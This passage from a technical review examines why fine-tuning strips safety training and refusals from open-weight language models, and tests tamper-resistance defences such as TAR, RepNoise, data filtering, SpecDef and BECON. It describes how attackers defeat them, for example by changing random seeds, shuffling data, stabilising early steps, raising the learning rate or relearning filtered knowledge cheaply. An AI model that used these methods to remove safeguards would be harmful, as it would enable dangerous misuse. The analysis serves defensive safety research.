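The second path ended lower in every test, but it was also twice as long, so the difference could come from the extra training. There is no 400-step run at β = 0.01 to rule this out. The scores are also noisy. A single run in Pollanen's main sweep scored +1.25 for sycophancy at the setting where the five-seed average was −0.75.

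Even a properly controlled difference wouldn't prove that a barrier exists, because where a short run ends depends on where it started in any landscape. In a bowl of curvature k, the gap between two runs shrinks by a factor of e^(−kt) over time t. If kt is 0.5, 61% of the gap remains, and in a flat direction all of it does. Extending the final stage would help, because the gap would keep shrinking in a bowl, while a barrier would keep the runs apart until noise carried one of them across.

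Pollanen also reports an abrupt transition in Mistral 7B, whose logic score was positive only at a few values of β near 0.01. Within this band, the score fell from +0.16 at β = 0.008 to −0.06 at 0.009, then rose to +0.04 at 0.010. But scores from repeated runs at the nearby value of 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so some of these sign changes may be chance. Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B showed no such band.

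Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences. In the usual derivation of DPO, β multiplies the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a higher value should keep the trained model closer to the original. It is therefore hard to tell which of the two paths put more pressure on the model. None of the tests measured refusals.

### What makes safety training wear off faster

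If drift is responsible, the time to failure depends on how strongly the new data push the model's weights and how sensitive the old behaviour is to movement in that direction. In the Fisher-matrix estimate for refusals, the damage grows with the squared distance moved and with the curvature along that direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the same rule for knowledge from pretraining.

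*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* connects curvature to the training mix. The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on mixtures with different shares of fine-tuning data, and then returned it to pretraining data. If g is the gradient of the loss on the fine-tuning data, h the gradient on the pretraining data and H the curvature matrix of the fine-tuning loss, one step back at learning rate η changes the fine-tuning loss by about

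−η(g·h) + (η²/2) · hᵀHh

The first term raises the loss when the gradients conflict, because g·h is then negative. When the gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero, but the second can still raise the loss. The second term became more important as the share of fine-tuning data grew, because the loss had become sharper along the direction in which the model moved back.

For safety training, this suggests that a developer who uses only refusals in the final stage creates a more fragile model than one who mixes in ordinary text. The experiment varied the proportion of new data, while Huang and colleagues varied its diversity. In both cases, more uniform training was easier to undo. Neither result depends on mini-batch noise, since the second term is present even when every step uses all the data.

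Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety weakened more when models' internal representations of the safety data and the later fine-tuning data were similar. Choosing dissimilar data reduced a harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This reduction is modest, so dissimilar data slow the loss of safety training without preventing it.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* concludes the opposite, that damage depends on the task and not on similarity. It relies partly on work in which natural measures of similarity predicted a task's effects poorly. The two sides may disagree because they measure different things. Two datasets that look unrelated to a reader can still activate the same weights, and a gradient can change only the weights that the data activate. Similar internal representations should therefore predict damage better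 than similar topics do.

Some examples in a harmless dataset damage safety training more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* sorted the Dolly collection by the size of each example's gradient, then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from different parts of the range. The KL columns measure how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities were from those of the pretrained model and the safety-trained model.

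| Model | Examples chosen | Attack success rate | KL to pretrained model | KL to safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Many of the large-gradient examples were harmless questions with very short answers, which clashed with the long answers the models had learned to give in post-training. Capping the size of the gradients didn't solve the problem, which suggests that their direction matters too.

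The study presents the KL figures as evidence for elasticity, since the examples that damaged safety most also moved the models closest to their pretrained versions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because safety training is part of the difference between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version. A model that loses that training for any reason will tend to move towards the pretrained version, with or without elasticity.

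The study also tested whether the gradients point from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones. The test covered only the 1,000 weights in each part of the network that post-training had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the gradients' cosine similarity with the direction back to the pretrained weights was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for medium-gradient ones. The middle layers showed no difference between the two groups, so the evidence that the gradients point back toward the pretrained weights is weak.

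*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* provides stronger evidence, because blocking movement back towards earlier behaviour more than halved harmfulness. Movement in that direction therefore contributes to the damage in that set-up, but drift also predicts a push along a known direction.

Guo and colleagues found that examples with strong, weak and random gradients all broke safety about equally, which fits poorly with the threefold difference in the table. They used different models and selection rules, so how much gradient size matters may depend on the set-up.

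### The runs that would decide it

Comparing fine-tuning runs with and without mini-batch noise would test the metastability account most directly. The ten-example run on Llama 2 had no such noise, but it was not paired with a noisy run on the same data. Researchers could train one set of models on small batches drawn from 100 examples and another set on all 100 at once, with the same learning rate and number of steps. They would also have to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so adds noise even with full batches. If only the models trained with noise stopped refusing harmful requests, noise would be the cause.

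The comparison needs many more seeds than the three that Rosati and colleagues used. With 30 runs, the ratio of the delay's standard deviation to its mean would be accurate to about 0.2. That is enough to distinguish the value of 1 expected from escape from the 0.1 or less seen in most of the ELM and harmful fine-tuning runs, excluding short delays. Testing the model after every step would remove the rounding, and using plain SGD would avoid the uncertainty about Adam's temperature. Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate would add a check missing from the published sweep.

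Researchers should run the same tests on fine-tuning with harmless data. Harmless examples train a model less directly against refusing than harmful ones do, so a barrier is more likely to survive.

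## Tests of models built to resist fine-tuning

Defences against fine-tuning differ in what they would change in the landscape, and therefore in how they would slow an attacker down.

| Change | Why fine-tuning would take longer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A local trap | The run has to climb before it can descend | Raising the loss between a model and its unsafe versions |
| Greater distance | The weights have further to go | Weight distortion in image classifiers |
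| Altered curvature | Steps overshoot in steep directions or achieve little in flat ones | Spectral methods, which rescale the weight matrices |
| Absent knowledge | The model has to learn the material for the first time | Filtering the pretraining data |

Only the trap needs an energy barrier. The other changes could delay an attacker even if fine-tuning ran downhill all the way.

### Training against simulated attacks

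A developer can attack a model during its own training and correct whatever goes wrong. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They first gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an ordinary kind of unlearning, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. They then repeated these steps 750 times:

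1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it worse at the hazardous material.
3. Apply that change to the original model, along with another that keeps its behaviour on harmless text the same.

The third step is an approximation. Changing the starting weights also changes the path of the attack, so an exact calculation would have to include the curvature of the attacker's loss along that path. TAR leaves the curvature out and treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. The training therefore never computes the shape of the landscape between the model and the attacker's goal, and we can't tell from the method alone whether it builds a trap.

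Tamirisa and colleagues found that the goal in the second step matters a great deal. When they maximised the attacker's loss, it exploded in the first few steps of the attack but was low again later. Maximising entropy, which makes the model as unsure as possible about the next word, worked better and eventually thwarted the simulated attacker throughout the 64 steps.

They tested the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. Guessing scores 25%. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each subject, most of them 500 steps long. RMU, in the table, is an unlearning method without protection against tampering.

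| Subject and defence | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) | Other knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Biology, RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Biology, TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 67.6% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 28.4% | 27.1% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 29.5% | 42.2% | 66.8% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 23.6% | 28.6% | 60.7% |

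The averages make TAR look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30% or below, but four raised it to 60% or more. The highest score was 68%, almost that of the undefended model.

TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% for a TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. The TAR model's conversation score had already dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

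### The same attacks with new random seeds

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reran three of the original biology attacks on the published TAR model, five times each, using the original code. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Some of the new runs gave similar results, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

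RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards noise, had the same weakness. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most harmful of five runs produced a model about as harmful as one attacked without the defence, at two of the three learning rates.

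The loss curves suggest that the wide scatter between seeds came from instability early in training, although metastability theory also predicts such scatter when there is a barrier. In two of the original attacks on TAR, the gradients were very large at first and the loss rose sharply within a few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. When they stabilised the start of the run, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the attack consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

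A barrier would have the opposite effect, because smaller steps carry less noise and make an escape take longer. TAR's protection looks more like the instability that occurs when steps are too large for the curvature. Smaller steps avoid that instability, so a steep landscape can stop an attacker whose steps are too large even if it contains no trap.

Both models also still had the material they were supposed to have lost. TAR regained most of its hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on text about general biology, which it was meant to keep. RepNoise largely went back to giving harmful answers after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples.

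The knowledge could be drawn out of an early version of TAR without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but more than 45% when the questions were in Llama 3's usual chat format and a person or GPT-4o graded the full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

### TamperBench

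These reruns covered only two defences. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to compare many models under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine tampering threats. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Two of the threats are fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning on harmful data, and the last changes the model's activations while it runs but not its weights.

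For every pair of model and threat, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are. They picked the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam. Without that limit, an attack that makes the model useless can seem to succeed. In one case, Qwen3 8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

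At least one threat pushed each model's harmfulness above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size didn't help either, since Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under the same kind of attack that brought the 8B version to 0.83. Other researchers, however, have found wider safety basins in larger models.

TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, more than any other defence the study singles out. But the TAR-trained model's exam score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of its apparent safety may come from this loss of ability, because StrongREJECT gives lower harmfulness scores to vague or unconvincing answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the exam score intact and reduced harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against harmful fine-tuning.

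Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' general knowledge, yet those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version they tuned still ended at 0.82 or higher. A low barrier could produce this pattern if it survived the weak attack but not the strong one. A defence that only slightly delayed the damage could also produce it, because the weak attack contained only as much harmful data as 1.3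 steps of purely harmful training.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures safety and ability every 100 steps during an attack instead of only at the end, then multiplies the two scores and adds up the results over the run. TAR came last of eleven models, although its average safety score, the share of hazardous biology questions it got wrong, was 0.917. Random guessing on four options would give 0.75, so the model was probably failing to produce usable answers rather than lacking the knowledge.

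### Claims in thousands, tests in hundreds

Hossain and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps. They take this from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), but its published version gives the developers' claims in fine-tuning examples and the outside results in steps.

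Some of these figures count examples and others count training steps. In batches of 32, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps, so some of the claims and the tests may be closer than they seem. But the difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap. Qi and colleagues report that an earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while their own attacks succeeded after 1,000.

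The choice of attacks explains more of it. Of the 28 attacks in that earlier version, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An average over these attacks depends on which settings the developers included. TamperBench avoids this problem by searching for the worst case, as an attacker would.

Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't protect a model against changes that someone makes to its weights without any training.

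### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, fine-tuning can't uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data that included text about biological threats and some on data without it. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the pieces that software splits text into.

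Their filter first checks documents against a list of suspicious terms and keeps those with fewer than two, which make up more than 90% of the data. The stronger version removes all the rest. A weaker version sends those from the final stage of training to a small classifier and keeps the ones it classifies as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and caused no visible loss of other abilities.

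O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden topic comes up. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened it but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on biological threats. TAR and RepNoise had both failed this kind of test, in which the fine-tuning data is unrelated to the forbidden topic.

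In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make. But those datasets and tests now exist, and the cost of collecting truly dangerous material is unknown.

The filtered models still did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with a search tool may not need to know the material. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

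How developers filter pretraining data also matters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues cite work that found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective.

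For safety training, the most important limit of filtering training data is that it may not stop fine-tuning from changing a model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. If so, filtering can't protect a model's refusals, but it can limit what the model can reveal once fine-tuning has removed them.

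### Protein models and the price of relearning

In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of proteins much as a language model predicts words. To test filtering, the researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

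Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, since from the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid nearly all of this. The table gives the computation needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations). The figures are ranges because Maiwald and colleagues tested the models only at intervals.

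| Model size | Predicting viral proteins | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion weights | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case cost less than $80 in rented computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 if the attacker already had the data. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

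Some of the rise in cost comes from larger models needing more computing power per token, not from resistance. The 3-billion-weight model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-weight one. It therefore needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens to recover on the first task, which may not be an increase. Between 150 and 650 million weights, the number of tokens rose roughly two to four times. If the number stopped rising, recovery in a model 100 times the size of the largest one would cost only about $8,000.

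Larger models needed more tokens to recover than smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, since larger models learn more from each step, but filtering had left them further behind, and this outweighed their faster learning. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

The protein models were less resistant to harmless data than the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. The same data also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear gap remained between the two. A model can evidently use related material to learn some of what a filter removes. Scale, an AI data company, and its partners similarly found that harmful knowledge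 may persist in the hidden layers of other biological models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

### A barrier or more to relearn?

Llama 2 lost many of its refusals in five steps of fine-tuning. Most defences added after pretraining last for hundreds of steps at best, while the effects of filtering the pretraining data lasted for up to 10,000. These figures come from different models and tests, but they differ enough for their order to be informative.

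Metastability theory can fit this order too easily. Under Arrhenius' law, barrier heights that differ by only 7.6 times the temperature produce a 2,000-fold difference in waiting time, and nobody has measured the heights. The theory also doesn't explain why filtering should create the highest barrier. Leaving documents out of pretraining gives the model a high loss on those documents rather than a barrier around its weights, and that loss probably starts to fall as soon as someone trains on them.

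A simpler explanation is that how long fine-tuning takes depends on how much the model has to learn. Safety training and most unlearning methods leave the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make the model use it again, while a model trained on filtered data has to learn it for the first time. This also explains why fine-tuning on unrelated data restored the knowledge in TAR models but not in the filtered language models.

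Relearning takes much less text than the filter removed. The stronger filter removed about 42 billion of the first 500 billion tokens, assuming the removed documents were of average length. The attack used less than 1% as many tokens, because the filter also removed a lot of harmless text and the model already knew general biology.

The size of the drop in performance is also a poor guide to how long relearning takes. In the protein study, filtering did the most damage on viruses that infect humans, yet the 650-million-parameter model had caught up on them by the first test after fine-tuning began. Catching up on unclassified viruses and those that infect bacteria took at least seven times as much computing power. One family, the retroviruses, dominates the human group, so there may have been less variety to learn. The relearning account therefore needs a measure of how much distinct information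 is missing, which a test score doesn't provide.

Metastability theory doesn't explain every difference between defences. TAR, for example, resisted some attacks because the attacks were unstable, even though the knowledge was still in the model.

Researchers could separate the two accounts by fine-tuning a filtered model on only some of the topics it missed. If the model has to relearn each topic, the topics left out of fine-tuning should mostly stay missing. If a single barrier holds back all the knowledge, those topics should return too once training crosses it. The protein results favour relearning, since filtering out only some viral families hurt predictions for those families but had little effect on the rest.

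## How high a barrier would have to be

Suppose a developer managed to put a safety-trained model behind a real energy barrier. Rearranging Arrhenius' law gives the height it would need:

ΔE ≥ T · ln(N/τ₀)

ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the effective temperature, N is the number of training steps the safeguard should survive, and τ₀ is the number it would survive with almost no barrier. Llama 2 lost many of its refusals in five steps, so 10 steps is a reasonable guess for τ₀.

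| Steps to survive | Barrier if the average run should last that long | Barrier if 99% of runs should |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3T | 6.9T |
| 1,000 | 4.6T | 9.2T |
| 10,000 | 6.9T | 11.5T |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5T | 16.1T |

Raising the average escape time from 100 steps to 10,000, about as long as the best filtered models lasted, requires a barrier three times as high. An average of 10,000 steps is still a weak guarantee, because 63% of runs would escape sooner. The attacker can also try again. Once the weights have settled, the chance of escape at each step doesn't depend on how long a run has lasted, so 100 runs of 100 steps are together about as likely to succeed as one run of 10,000.

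All these heights are multiples of the temperature T, which the attacker sets. If the attacker raises the temperature tenfold by reducing the batch size, the developer needs a barrier ten times as high, 69T instead of 6.9T, where T is the original temperature. With the original barrier, the safeguard would last about 20 steps instead of 10,000. A tenfold increase in the learning rate requires a barrier of 92T, because each step then also covers more time, which reduces τ₀ to a single step.

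The attacker can raise the temperature until the resulting model is no longer useful. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, relearning after ELM succeeded across a thirtyfold range of learning rates, which corresponds to a thirtyfold range of temperatures under plain SGD and perhaps a 900-fold range under Adam.

The developer would also have to know how high the barrier is. In the 170-parameter network, estimates from two methods differed by at least a factor of five. If the developer believed the barrier was 6.9T but it was really a fifth of that, it would last 40 steps.

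### If the noise follows another law

If the noise is proportional to the loss, the formula of Mori and colleagues gives a requirement for the ratio of the losses:

loss at pass / loss at minimum ≥ (N/τ₀)^(1/p)

The power p depends on the temperature, the curvature and the number of clearly curved directions. At p = 10, the loss at the pass has to be 1.26 times the starting loss for the barrier to hold for 100 steps, and 2.0 times for 10,000. If the starting loss is 0.1, doubling it adds just 0.1. But a safety-trained model might have a loss of 4 on harmful answers, and the loss at the pass would then have to be 8. A model that gives 100,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 11.5, so the developer could not raise the pass much above 8 unless the model was confidently wrong.

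A rise in temperature increases the required barrier more under this law. With two curved directions, a tenfold rise cuts p from 10 to 1, and the ratio needed for 10,000 steps goes from 2 to 1,000. With ten curved directions, the same rise takes p from 10 to below zero, so the formula gives no stable minimum, however high the barrier is.

For heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.5, the valley has to be 22 times as wide to hold the model for 10,000 steps instead of 100. Gradient clipping makes it easier to hold the model that long, but the attacker decides whether to clip. Under Wang and Rhee's scaling law for clipped gradients, each extra jump needed to escape multiplies the escape time by about 32 at a learning rate of 0.001, so widening the valley to require two more jumps would be enough.

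| What sets the wait | To last 10,000 steps instead of 100 | To offset a tenfold higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | 3 times the height | 13 times the height |
| Ratio of losses, p = 10 | A ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.26 | A ratio above 1,000, or impossible |
| Width of the valley, α = 1.5, no clipping | 22 times the width | 10 times the width |
| Length of a slope, no barrier | 100 times the length | 10 times the length |

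An energy barrier is therefore the most efficient way to lengthen the wait at a fixed temperature, but it protects poorly against someone who can raise the temperature.

### Walls steeper than the push

A barrier also has to survive the push from the attacker's data. In the tilted double well, a push above 0.385 removed a barrier of 0.25. For a well of that shape but any size, some barrier remains only if

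height > 0.65 × push × distance from floor to pass

where the height is the barrier's height before the push. At a temperature of 0.02, a barrier of 0.14 is enough for 10,000 steps without a push. With a push of 1 over a distance of 1, the original barrier has to be 0.91, and the first 0.65 of that only keeps the barrier from vanishing. If the valley is ten times as wide, it has to be at least 6.5 high for any barrier to remain. A developer who widens the valley to resist heavy-tailed noise therefore has to raise it in proportion.

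Both conditions concern the loss on the attacker's data, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The attacker chooses the examples and can add terms to the objective with gradients as large as they like, so no finite barrier is steep enough to withstand every objective.

With cross-entropy loss, no set of weights can sit in a valley for every harmful answer. The slope of the loss for one fragment of text is the average slope of all the possible fragments' scores, weighted by their probabilities, minus the slope of the target fragment's score. If the result is zero whichever fragment the attacker picks as the target, all the scores have the same slope, and small changes in the weights leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Weights that are a resting point for every harmful answer are therefore on a plateau, where training is slow because the loss is flat.

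### The argument against traps

Rosati and colleagues advise against traps altogether. They argue that poor local minima are rare in deep networks, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that noisy training can escape them.

The claim about rarity goes back to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska and Henaff, 2014), which compares a simple network to a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. The number of local minima with a loss well above the lowest shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The comparison assumes, among other things, that certain variables are independent, so it describes a random landscape. It suggests that training from a random start rarely gets stuck, but it doesn't rule out a developer building a trap on purpose.

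Results about typical minima don't tell us which minima someone could construct deliberately. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) gives a general method for constructing poor minima, and *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a proof that they can exist in networks of any width. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) uses only unlabelled training data to construct starting points that lead SGD to solutions it normally avoids.

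However, these constructions are less useful to a developer than they seem. For smooth activation functions, which most recent language models use, the 2019 proof relies on training labels chosen to suit the minimum, but in harmful fine-tuning the attacker chooses the labels. A local minimum also doesn't necessarily have a barrier around it. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed poor minima that training can leave along a path on which the loss never rises, so ΔE is zero. They proved that every poor minimum is like this in extremely wide networks of a certain shape. This is a better argument against traps than rarity is, although the theorem covers fully connected networks and not language models.

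In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to trap a model in a "hard-to-escape local optimum" for chosen tasks, such as inferring private information from photographs. Their method alternates between training the model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks and retraining it on its original task. Across six image-model architectures and seven restricted tasks, fine-tuning a protected model took about as much computation as training one from scratch, or more. They also varied the attacker's optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

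That is the best evidence that deliberate construction can work, but greater distance or unstable steps could have caused the delay instead of a barrier. TAR also trains against simulated attacks, and it failed when other researchers changed the random seeds.

The claim of intractability is the weakest of the three. It rests partly on *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023), which studies how hard it is, in the worst case, to find a point where a function's slope is nearly zero. The problem is as hard as any in a large class of local-search problems, so probably no algorithm has a running time that grows only with the number of digits of precision. But ordinary gradient descent still finds such points, and making the slope ten times smaller takes at most about 100 times as many steps.

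Rosati and colleagues also cite *How to trap a gradient flow* (Bubeck and Mikulincer, 2020). The "trap" in the title is a search technique that narrows down a region in which a downhill path must meet a flat point. A developer instead needs to find weights with a high loss on harmful data, a low loss on everything else and high barriers on all sides. That may well be harder, but neither paper studies it.

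Noise does eventually free the model from a trap, but a developer needs to know how long that takes. Rosati and colleagues cite two works for the claim that noise defeats traps. One is by Tzen and colleagues, whose theorem allows the escape to take exponentially long. The other, as Tzen and colleagues describe it, guarantees a running time with a factor that generally grows exponentially with the number of weights and with the inverse of the temperature.

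An attacker can also choose a more effective kind of noise. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports on classifiers started at poor minima with zero training loss, including one minimum constructed deliberately. Ordinary SGD would stay there forever, because mini-batch noise vanishes at zero loss. Adding random errors to the labels let the classifiers leave these minima, and accuracy on new images came within 1% of normal for training started at the constructed minimum. Wang and Rhee deliberately add heavy-tailed noise to make training leave narrow minima, which makes the escape time polynomial instead of exponential.

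So the three steps don't rule out traps. The stronger case against them is that the attacker controls both the loss and the noise.

### Inflating the curvature

Rosati and colleagues also reject greater distance as a defence, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. Their method, SpecDef, instead makes the loss so sharply curved that any useful learning rate is too high.

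Suppose one layer multiplies a signal by 1. A developer can replace it with two layers, the first multiplying by 100 and the second by 0.01. The output is the same, but changing the second weight by 0.01 now changes the output by 1 instead of 0.01, and the curvature in that direction is 10,000 times as high. Training will overshoot unless the learning rate stays below 0.0002. At that rate, a weight elsewhere in the network with a curvature of 1 needs at least 5,000 steps to get most of the way to its minimum.

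SpecDef does this in five randomly chosen layers. It enlarges the 25 largest singular values of each weight matrix (its strongest stretching factors) and adds a layer that cancels the effect. Even multiplying them by a billion changed scores on standard tests by at most one percentage point.

When Rosati and colleagues used a factor of 2,500 on the ELM model, every attempt to relearn hazardous biology broke the model at all five learning rates. Refusals were harder to protect. With a factor of 1,000 at the lowest learning rate, the defence sped up harmful fine-tuning from 293 steps to 33. The average harmfulness score was 67%, although at least one of the three models had partly broken down. With a factor of 1 million, every run broke the model, and harmfulness stayed below 5%.

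The speed-up makes sense in the two-layer example. If the steep direction is the one the attacker wants, a tiny change in the weight has a large effect. High curvature slows training only along the other directions.

SpecDef makes the attacker's training steps unstable, so the attacker ends up with a broken model, whereas a barrier would hold the model in place. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. They therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental loss of safeguards, but don't expect them to stop determined attackers.

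They extend this conclusion to every method that works by slowing harmful training. This relies on their argument against traps, so the conclusion might not apply to a true energy barrier.

### Bounds on how long relearning takes

In April 2026, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, proposed a different measure of resistance. They add up, over all the steps of a relearning run, how far the loss is above its final value. For gradient descent on a loss shaped like a single bowl, they prove

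delay ≤ condition number × excess loss at the start

The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If it is 100 and the loss starts 4 above its final value, the delay is at most 400, the total from 100 steps with no progress. To raise that limit to 10,000 steps, a developer needs a condition number 100 times as large, whereas under Arrhenius' law a barrier three times as high is enough.

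The bound also sets a maximum time for relearning, but a developer needs a minimum, because relearning could be much faster than the bound. In a network with nearly flat directions, the smallest curvature is close to zero, so the bound allows almost any delay. The result is about drift, since a single bowl has no barriers.

Tran and Woo's experiments show how much the delay depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent on image classifiers, their method gave a long delay and good accuracy. When they used Adam to retrain an image generator on the content it had unlearned, adding their method to two existing ones shortened the delay by 4% and 5%.

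*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to relying on upper bounds and also derives lower bounds. These show that the loss can still fall quickly despite a high condition number, unless the gradients on harmful data are also small. The proofs also assume a single bowl and training without mini-batch noise.

The BECON method trains a model so that a small step along the harmful gradient barely lowers the harmful loss, and it also raises the condition number. When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful data, 23.9% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful without a defence. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

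When the data were all harmful, BECON delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

| Passes through the harmful data | BECON | TAR | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 42.6% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 50.6% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 54.5% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 55.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 54.9% | 55.8% |

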